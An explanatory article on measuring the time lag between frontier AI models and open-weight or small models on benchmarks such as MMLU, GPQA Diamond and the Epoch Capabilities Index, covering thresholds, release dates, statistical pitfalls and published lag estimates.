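# How long small and open-weight AI models take to match frontier exam scores

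## What the lag is and which exams it is measured on

After a leading AI model first reaches a given score on an exam, models that anyone can download and models small enough for a home computer usually reach the same score some months later. This delay is the lag. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. Both models score above 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

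The 70 percent line is a threshold, a fixed score, and the lag is measured from the dates when each group of models first crosses it. The frontier is the best score that any publicly available model has reached by a given day, and a closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 73.3 percent on GPQA Diamond and 92.3 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.5 and 90.8 percent for R1. A model can therefore cross a threshold while still trailing another model. R1 passed 70 percent on GPQA Diamond and 90 percent on MMLU but scored below o1-preview on both, although the GPQA Diamond gap is only three or four questions out of 198, which is too few to mean much.

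The definition counts only publicly available models. On the same September day, OpenAI published a score of 77.3 percent for the full o1, but that score did not count toward the frontier until OpenAI released the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, points out that laboratories may reach a score well before they sell a model that has it. The delay is therefore probably longer when measured against what a company has internally than against its products. Raschka also puts R1 130 days behind on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models of different years on one scale. On that scale too, the first closed model at R1's level dates from the day of o1-preview.

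The lag is roughly the time governments and defenders have between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in a model anyone can copy. It also matters in a takeoff, a period when AI progress becomes much faster, often because AI does the research. Each month of lag would then contain more progress, so a delay that looks short today could separate models of very different ability.

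### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a very long calculation that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. The numbers inside the calculation are its parameters, or weights. They start random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the predictions. The model receives the training text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Researchers usually measure a model's size in parameters and its training data in tokens.

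Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (abbreviated FLOP) that the whole process takes. A rule of thumb gives it from the other two quantities:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, calculates 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3-8B has about a fiftieth of the parameters and was trained on almost as much text, so its total is about a fiftieth as large, 7.2 × 10²³.

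The rule is approximate. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI gets 6.3 × 10²⁴ from the formula and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the hours that Meta's chips ran, and settles on a value in between. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. R1 is built on such a model, DeepSeek-V3, which Guo and colleagues report has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twelfth of the figure for Llama 3.1-405B, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total.

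Total parameters still determine how much memory a model needs, because the computer must keep all of them loaded. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, while a consumer graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes at most.

The formula also leaves out the stages that follow the initial training on text, such as the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. It doesn't count compute spent on another model whose outputs are used for training, a technique known as distillation. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way on the outputs of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes in its entry for Flash that the model's true total implicitly includes the compute used to train Pro.

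### Open-weight and small are different properties

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks such releases to see how quickly frontier capabilities become widely accessible. The developer may keep the training data and code private, and may attach conditions to the weights. Among open-weight models, Epoch AI labels Mistral 7B as unrestricted, Llama 3.1 as restricted in use and Mistral Large 2 as non-commercial. A licence limits what a law-abiding company will do with a model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights still has them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can weaken the safety protections of a public model such as R1 by training it further.

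A small model is one that can run on a single consumer graphics card or less, and any claim about small models needs a stated parameter limit. Many open-weight models are far larger. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical questions, ranging from Google's MedGemma 4B, with 4 billion parameters, to DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion in total and 49 billion active. Both can be downloaded, but a hospital could run the first on hardware it already owns, while the second needs a rack of specialised servers.

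Some models are small but not open-weight. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku are the light, cheap members of their families, and Epoch AI lists both as available only through their developers' services. Neither company has published a parameter count, so outsiders cannot check whether either model would fit on a single card. For that reason, work on small models relies mostly on open-weight ones, and it is easy to confuse being small with being open-weight.

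Small size and open weights spread capability in different ways. A cheap closed model gives millions of users access to an ability, but the developer can monitor it, change it or switch it off. The developer loses that control over a trillion-parameter open-weight model, but only an organisation with serious hardware can run it. A model that is both small and open-weight is free of the developer's control and doesn't need such hardware. "N months behind" can therefore refer to at least two delays, one for open-weight models of any size and one for models below a size limit. R1's 130 days are a delay for open-weight models of any size, so they don't measure how long it takes for a comparable model to run on a home computer.

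### The four exams

Many of the dated scores that people use to compute lags come from four multiple-choice exams. The figures below are for the questions that evaluators normally use to score a model.

| Exam | Questions | Options | Score by guessing | Human reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 4 | 25% | Lay people 34.5%; experts 89.8% (estimate) |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 | about 11% | None in general use |
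| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% | Skilled non-experts 34%; experts 65% to just under 70% |
| MedQA (English) | 1,273 | 4 | 25% | Pass 60%; expert 87% |

MMLU is the oldest and broadest of the exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 57 subjects, which range from elementary mathematics and US history to law and professional medicine and have at least 100 test questions each. Graduate students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The exam has 15,908 questions, including some set aside as worked examples and for tuning.

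Of the two human scores for MMLU, only the 34.5 percent was measured. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the test to people without special training, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They estimated the 89.8 percent. For the component exams with published results, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is about 87 percent for the USMLE, and for the rest they made "an educated guess". The estimate therefore describes a group of top candidates, each taking the exam in their own subject.

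By 2024 the leading models had similar scores near the top of MMLU, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version with 14 broader subjects. They removed 5,886 of the original questions as too easy and added new ones from a science and engineering website and two sets of university-level problems. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote extra wrong answers to bring the options up to ten, and human experts removed any supposedly wrong answer that was actually correct. After this, 83 percent of the questions had ten options and the average was 9.47, so random guessing would score slightly above 10 percent.

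The number of answer options changes what a score means. If a model knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest, a score of 60 percent implies that it knows roughly 47 percent of the answers on a four-option exam and roughly 55 percent on MMLU-Pro. This is a simplification, since real models can often rule out an option or two, but it shows why a 60 percent threshold doesn't represent the same level of knowledge on every exam.

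To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues tested eight open-weight models of 6 to 13 billion parameters on MMLU and dropped as too easy every question that more than four of them got right. At least half of these models therefore got each remaining MMLU question wrong. This made the exam better at separating models and also somewhat biased against small ones. However, MMLU-Pro scores are steadier, varying by about 2 percentage points across 24 wordings of the instructions, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. A swing of 4 or 5 points is enough to shift the date on which a model family crosses a threshold.

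GPQA Diamond is far smaller and much harder than MMLU. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, "Google-proof" meaning that looking things up is not supposed to help much. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, and Diamond is a subset of 198 selected for quality and difficulty. Each question is worth half a percentage point, and a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone, compared with less than half a point on MMLU.

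Two expert scores for GPQA Diamond are in circulation. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports that PhD experts score 65 percent on the Diamond questions and that skilled non-experts with web access score 34 percent. But the 65 percent seems to belong to GPQA more widely, since Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of an open library of AI tests, gives it for a set of 448 questions. OpenAI recruited its own PhD experts to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70 percent, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The 70 percent threshold that o1-preview and R1 crossed is therefore close to expert performance on Diamond, while 65 percent is a lower threshold with less support as Diamond's expert score.

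The medical exam is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) compiled in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the USMLE, of which they reserved 1,273 for testing. They randomly deleted one wrong answer from each question to leave four options. Many questions describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. In one, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination after having unprotected sex on a trip, and the options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis.

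The usual human marks for MedQA are 60 percent for a pass and 87 percent for an expert. *AgentClinic* (2024), a paper on simulated clinics, cites earlier work by Liévin and colleagues for both, and Nananukul and Kejriwal also compare their models with them. The 87 equals the 95th-percentile USMLE score in the MMLU paper. If the two figures share an origin, "expert" here means an outstanding exam candidate, not an experienced doctor.

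The questions for all four benchmarks are on the internet, so they can end up in training data. The benchmarks also date from between 2020 and 2024, and they have since become too easy for frontier models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of about 95 percent in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the exam on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations. The four exams are still useful for dating past crossings, because years of scores exist for both closed and open-weight models, but comparing today's best models requires newer tests.

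### The frontier and the open-weight leaders in late 2026

On 27 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations that lean towards coding, research and office work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored highest, with 58 points. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each scored 32. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's light and cheap line, scored 36. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights.

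It did so eight days later, on 4 November. As of 3 December, Raschka placed Claude Fable 5.2 at the frontier of the separate Progress Index, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, with 323.

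## Computing a lag from dated scores

A lag is the time between the leading group's first crossing of a threshold score and the following group's. To compute it, an analyst fixes the exam and its settings, sets the threshold, defines the two groups and finds the first model in each to cross. The analyst then checks that no untested model crossed earlier, subtracts the two dates, and repeats the process for many thresholds. Choices such as which exam to use and which day counts as a model's release can change the result by months.

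### Choosing the exam and its settings

A model's exam score depends on how the evaluator words the instructions, how long the model may reason, whether it can use tools and how many attempts are averaged. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions, repeats, response format, scoring and tool use for each test. Small and open-weight models need the same settings as frontier models, or the lag will partly reflect the difference in settings.

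A model's score now depends heavily on its reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it thinks before it answers. On version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is nearly as large as the 26 points that then separated Opus 5.5 from the best open-weight models. The Progress Index charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* show each model at its highest-scoring setting, which is suitable for finding when a score first became possible at any price. An analyst who cares about cheap, widespread use would cap the cost per task instead.

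Developers' own scores are available on release day, and for many older models they are the only ones. But they often mix settings. *Kimi K3*, the documentation for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares several models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal. Moonshot ran its own model in its own harness, the software through which a model issues commands. For the rival models, it used the best scores it could find from the developer of GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis and OpenAI. That is generous to the rivals, but the comparison still mixes four harnesses.

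Developers can also choose which results to publish. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks, reduces the effect of this selection by including Epoch AI's own test runs and leaderboards that publish every result. Independent scores are better where they exist for both groups, although they arrive later and cover fewer models.

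Another choice is between one exam and a composite index. A single exam is easy to interpret, since a pass on a fixed set of medical licensing questions needs the same number of right answers in any year. Its useful life is short, though. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that sets out the method behind the ECI, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. A composite index gets around this by linking exams through the models that took more than one of them. The usual tool is a logistic curve for each exam:

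expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the exam's difficulty (the ability at which a model would score 50 percent) and a is the steepness of the curve. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, which puts even models that never took the same exam on one scale.

The drawback of a composite index is that a point on its scale has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. It scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and old scores shift slightly whenever new data enter the fit. A crossing date on the index can therefore change even if nobody has retested the model.

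The mix of exams in a composite also affects the measured gap. When Moonshot's later model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October 2026, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quoted an Artificial Analysis score of 55, three points behind Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of its index to version 5, which draws mostly on private test sets or withheld answers. Kimi's score fell to 46 and its gap to Opus 5.5 grew to 12 points, although neither model had changed.

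### Setting the threshold and defining the groups

A threshold can be a score that has a meaning outside the comparison, such as the 60 percent pass mark on MedQA, which suits a question about medical advice. It can also be one of a series of evenly spaced scores, such as every 5 percentage points. Using a series produces many lags, so the result doesn't depend on one pair of models.

Some analysts use the open-weight model's own score as the threshold. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the gap as D − T, where D is the release date of an open-weight model with index score S and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. An open-weight model that scores 79 percent then has a lag measured at 79, whereas a grid with a line at 80 would ignore its last four points. But the thresholds then depend on the scores that released models happened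 to get.

The groups also need exact definitions. If the leading group includes every public model, a lag can never be negative, because an open-weight model that reaches a score first is itself the frontier and has a lag of zero. If the leading group includes only closed models, that same model has a negative lag. An open-weight model has come close to leading. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Epoch AI rated the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model.

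The measured lag can differ greatly depending on which groups are compared, even on the same index. Using the ECI, Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months between American and Chinese models, compared with three to four months between closed and open-weight ones.

A comparison with small models needs to specify numerical precision as well as a parameter limit. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, too much for a consumer graphics card, but only 16 gigabytes at half a byte. Because this compression can lower the score, the version that fits on the card has to reach the threshold itself.

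### Finding the first crossers and their dates

Few models are the first to reach any given score. Of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked in June 2026, only 23 had scored higher than every open-weight model before them.

Each of those models may have several dates. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. That 117-day gap is almost as long as R1's lag behind o1-preview. Open-weight models can have a further date, because developers sometimes sell access before they publish the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company had already been selling access for twelve days.

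The lag is calculated from release dates because the frontier includes only publicly available models, although announcement dates are better evidence of what developers were able to build. An open-weight model's release date is the day people could first download it.

The date also has to be the release date of the version the evaluator tested. DeepSeek released an updated R1 on 28 May 2025. Using the original release date, 20 January, for the updated model's score shortens the lag by 128 days. The test date doesn't matter, since a model released in March and tested in June could already do the same work in March.

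Missing scores can make a lag look too short or too long. The lag comes out too short if nobody tested the first closed model to cross the threshold, because the start date is then too late, and too long if the untested model was the first small or open-weight one to cross, which makes the end date too late. Missing scores are probably more common for small and open-weight models, at least in the ECI, because Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models and has spottier coverage of smaller ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because Epoch didn't yet have enough results to score newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

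An analyst can check for missed earlier crossings by listing the notable models released before each recorded crossing and seeing how the untested ones scored on similar exams. If one of them probably crossed first and would change the lag noticeably, the analyst should drop that threshold. These are judgement calls, and readers can only assess them if the analyst publishes the rejected thresholds with the reasons.

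### The lag in time and the gap in points

The scores and dates in this table are invented. It shows the position on 1 March of year 3.

| Threshold | First closed model (score) | Release | First open-weight model (score) | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Closed A (52%) | 1 January, year 1 | Open P (52%) | 1 April, year 1 | 3 months |
| 60% | Closed B (62%) | 1 July, year 1 | Open Q (62%) | 1 December, year 1 | 5 months |
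| 70% | Closed C (72%) | 1 January, year 2 | Open R (72%) | 1 August, year 2 | 7 months |
| 80% | Closed D (82%) | 1 July, year 2 | None yet | – | 8 months so far |

The lag belongs to a score, and the score gap belongs to a date:

lag at score s = first date a follower scores at least s − first date a leader scores at least s

score gap on date t = best leading score by t − best following score by t

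The lag at 70 percent is seven months. On 1 August of year 2, when Open R came out, the best closed score was 82 percent and the best open-weight score was 72 percent, a gap of 10 points.

A finer grid would add a threshold at 65 percent. Closed C and Open R were also the first to cross that threshold, on the same two dates as for 70 percent. The added threshold therefore provides no new evidence, and the pair should count only once.

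When the only available figure is a score gap, a simple conversion gives an approximate lag:

lag = score gap / yearly rate of frontier progress

The closed models in the table gain 10 points every half-year, or 20 points a year. A 10-point gap therefore equals a lag of 10 / 20 = 0.5 years, or six months. Comparing release dates gave seven months for the same model, because frontier scores rise in steps and Closed D had already been out for a month when Open R arrived.

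The weak point in converting a score gap into a lag is the rate of frontier progress. On the ECI, Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, a score of 150.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, a score of 159.4. At that rate, about 13 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of about seven months. On 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend. The frontier had risen at roughly 26 points a year since April, which reduces the lag for the same gap to less than four months. The second rate is less certain because Epoch AI had just changed the statistical model behind the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

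A score gap also depends on how the scale spaces its points, while a lag depends mainly on the order in which models pass a level. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale to track AI prices and then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of the models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998 where 1 is perfect. But the distances between models changed enough to shift the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the headline estimate of 0.73. Lags should therefore change much less than score gaps when a scale is revised in this way. Percentage gaps on a single exam are especially hard to convert into lags, because the last few points before 100 are usually harder to gain than points in the middle.

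### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

The seven-month lag in the table could be dated to January of year 2, when Closed C set the level, or to August of year 2, when Open R matched it. A forward-looking lag uses the leader's date and measures how long it takes until anyone can download an equally good model, which a government would want to know about a new closed model. A backward-looking lag uses the follower's date and measures how old the leading performance was when the new follower matched it.

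For recent releases, an average of forward-looking lags is too short if it includes only the thresholds that followers have already matched. An analyst writing in October cannot record a lag of more than three months for a threshold that a closed model crossed in July. Any threshold that followers match later will have a longer lag, but the October average leaves it out.

The same thing happens in the table. The three finished lags average five months, but that leaves out the 80 percent threshold, whose lag has reached eight months and hasn't ended. Counting it as eight raises the average to 5.75 months, and the true figure must be higher because that lag is still growing. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can correctly treat this lag as "at least eight months".

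Dating each lag at the follower's release makes comparisons over time fairer, because the same rule applies in every period. A backward-looking lag that grows from three months in 2025 to six months in 2026 suggests that followers have fallen further behind. Neither figure is a forecast of how long followers will take to match today's frontier. If the gap is widening, they will take longer than six months.

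Epoch AI has averaged the lag in two ways. In October 2025, it plotted the best ECI score to date for open-weight models and for the frontier as two lines, then measured the horizontal distance between them at every score both had reached. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked back to the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The second method includes the days spent waiting for the next open-weight release, so the change of method may explain part of any difference between the two averages.

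### Luck, extreme scores and ties

The first model to cross a threshold tends to have a score that is too high by chance. Suppose every score carries an independent random error of 3 points. Among five models of equal ability, the highest score will on average be about 3.5 points too high, and among twenty it will be about 5.6 points too high. If evaluators have tested twenty closed models and only five open-weight ones, random error alone puts the top closed score about 2 points ahead. At 20 points of progress a year, that adds more than a month to the measured lag.

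Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs each task in its coding test FrontierCode 2.0 three times. Repeated runs don't correct for questions that happen to suit the model, but an analyst can guard against that by checking whether it also matches the frontier score on a second exam of the same kind.

Thresholds near the score for guessing carry little information. On GPQA Diamond, a model that guesses blindly will reach 30 percent about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one of ten such models does so is roughly 40 percent. yaroslavvb found a similar problem at the bottom of the Artificial Analysis index, where Solar Mini scored higher than Mixtral 8x7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B, all stronger models of its time. Solar Mini would have counted as the best open-weight model of early 2024, so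 yaroslavvb excluded it by hand.

Scores near 100 percent are just as uninformative. On the logistic curve, a small gain in ability raises the score in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent. A one-point error in the score therefore corresponds to an error in ability about five times as large at 95 percent as at 50. For the versions of its index that cover one field, such as mathematics, Epoch AI adjusts scores to a common scale and requires a model to have adjusted scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks.

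The lag also depends on what counts as matching. In its October 2025 comparison, Epoch AI treated DeepSeek-V2, with an ECI of 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, with an ECI of 126, because the difference was not statistically significant. If matching required an equal or higher score, DeepSeek-V2 would have fallen one point short, and the measured lag would have been longer, ending only when a better open-weight model was released.

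To work out how much this matters, Edwards and Emberson drew random samples from all the benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and refitted the index to each sample. They counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. By this rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

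Under the lenient rule, noisier data shorten the lag, because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better. The stated range for Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, ran from 148.4 to 159.3 around an estimate of 151.6. GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, scored 158.2. An analyst who only checked whether GPT-5.5's score fell inside Kimi's range would conclude that there was no lag. Epoch AI's comparison is more precise because it compares both models within the same random sample, so errors that affect them equally cancel out. For a statement such as "open-weight models are N months behind", the strict rule is easier to defend, because it doesn't favor either side when the data are uncertain.

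### Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 and 93 days behind

Two correct lag figures for the same model can differ by a month if they are calculated on different dates. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka searched the Progress Index for the earliest closed model with at least the same score. This was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, on 1 September. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, but another 29 days had passed, so open-weight models were now 93 days behind.

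The 64-day lag was measured at a model's release, while the 93-day lag was measured for open-weight models as a group on a particular date. Between releases the lag grows by a day each day, and it drops when a better open-weight model arrives. If a record-setting open-weight model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days before each new release and average 109. Lags measured at release will therefore be shorter than a daily average, even if both use the same models and the same index. Using 23 October, the day Moonshot first sold access, as Kimi's release date would shorten its lag to 52 days.

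Kimi's score can also be used to test the conversion from points to time. On 3 December it trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 31 points, 337 to 368. Raschka's dates imply that closed models had reached 323 by 9 June, so the frontier gained about 45 points in the 177 days to 3 December, or 93 points a year. Dividing 31 by 93 gives a lag of about 122 days, while the calendar gives 93 days. The conversion overestimates the lag because the frontier moved faster than average after 1 September, gaining about 31 of the 45 points.

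## Reading the published estimates for open-weight models

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about six weeks to almost 20 months. They vary partly because the lag was much longer in early 2024 than it is now, and partly because analysts chose different tests, matching rules and periods. Because of these choices, analysts studying overlapping sets of releases have variously concluded that the lag is shrinking, flat or growing.

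### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI has published three estimates that cover general ability. In November 2024, it found that open-weight models had taken 5 to 22 months to match closed ones, depending on the benchmark. That range is now mainly of historical interest because it predates DeepSeek-R1 and every open-weight model near today's frontier.

For the next estimate, in October 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI instead of separate benchmarks. It reported that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. The underlying calculation gave an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and an average score gap of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied widely. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as taking about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while at other times the gap closed completely.

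The third estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months under the lenient matching rule and six under the strict one. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The score gap offers a rough check on these estimates. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Dividing the 8-point gap by that rate gives a lag of about seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points gives six to nine months. This is closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the lenient four, so for early 2026 "about six months" is a better reading of Epoch AI's data than the four months in its headline.

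The same check suggests that the October figure was also low. A gap of 7 points corresponds to six months at the faster rate of progress and 14 months at the slower one, and both rates occurred during the period.

The increase in Epoch AI's estimated lag, from three months to four in 2026, is very weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind. Epoch AI described the 2026 lag as slightly larger, but four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI changed its averaging method between the two estimates.

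Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its 2026 estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on the public ones that dominate the index, and closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's page about open-weight models listed no publication with a newer overall average. Its later comparisons each cover one field. In September it found a lag of about seven months on reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, and in October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for hacking and defending computer systems.

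Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives newer ECI scores. On 1 September 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, was five points ahead of the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that gap is a little over four months. Release dates give almost the same result. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K3, came out 133 days (4.4 months) before it.

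### Public and private benchmarks

Counting threshold crossings on separate benchmarks produces longer lags. In spring 2026, analysts applied that method to nine public and eight private benchmarks. They set a threshold every 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks and accepted about 110 crossings as reliable. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

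The lag in both sets was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. The sets have no benchmark in common, so their agreement makes it less likely that one odd test produced the trend. But many of the same models appear in both, so the sets could still share a cause of error.

The usual explanation for the difference between the public and private lags is that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public tests. Two other problems could make the private lag look longer than it is, though nobody has measured by how much. Evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty installation there can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the material in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped its closed models reach score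 thresholds early.

The average lags from this method also tend to be longer than the age of the closed models that an open-weight model has just matched. Suppose that closed models crossed 40, 45 and 50 percent in January, April and July, and that an open-weight model jumped from 38 to 52 percent in October. Its lags are nine, six and three months, which average six, but it matches the level closed models reached in July, three months earlier. Something like this happened with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The model closed a gap that had been open for about ten months, but it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

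This effect lengthens the lag on both public and private benchmarks, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. It does mean that "8 to 10 months" probably overstates the time between an open-weight model and the closed model it currently equals.

Splitting the data by subject added little. Reasoning tests had the longest lags, but all three were private, so the longer lags could be due to the subject, the withheld questions, or both. Counting only Chinese models as followers made almost no difference to the lag after July 2024. Before then, it lengthened the lag considerably, because Meta's American Llama models were among the open-weight leaders.

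### Catching the first closed model of each period

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report the steepest decline. They argue that every benchmark belongs to its time and that one set of tests cannot fairly measure models from both 2023 and 2026, so they divide the history into three periods, each with its own tests. They set the period's best result on each test to 100 and average the results with equal weight. They then measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of that period.

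| Period | Examples of tests | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | School mathematics, short programs, trivia | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | 19.7 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Competition mathematics, expert questions | OpenAI's o1 series | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, 2025 onward | Terminal work, web research, software engineering | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
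| Agentic, 2025 onward | Same as above | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves from one period to the next. Using separate tests for each period avoids comparing models on exams far too easy or hard for them. But three periods are very few for a trend, and the halving depends on which closed model counts as the first. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agentic tests, which makes it the more natural target. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of 29 percent.

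The 19.7-month figure also depends heavily on which models are compared. In the same early period, DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5, 7.5 months after GPT-4o came out. If that lag is used for the first period, the sequence becomes roughly 7.5, 8.5 and 5 to 6 months, and most of the decline disappears.

The first catch-up also comes much earlier on other tests. In July 2023, less than eight months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's debut, Llama 2-70B scored 113.6 on the ECI, slightly above the 113.0 scored by the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the SemiAnalysis tests, the same Llama model scored only 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

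One objection to the recent figures is that closed developers may now test their models for longer before release, which would make the lag look shorter because it is counted from release. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released the related Claude Fable 5. Judging by those two examples, counting from the end of training would lengthen every lag, but especially the lag behind GPT-4.

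### One release, several lags

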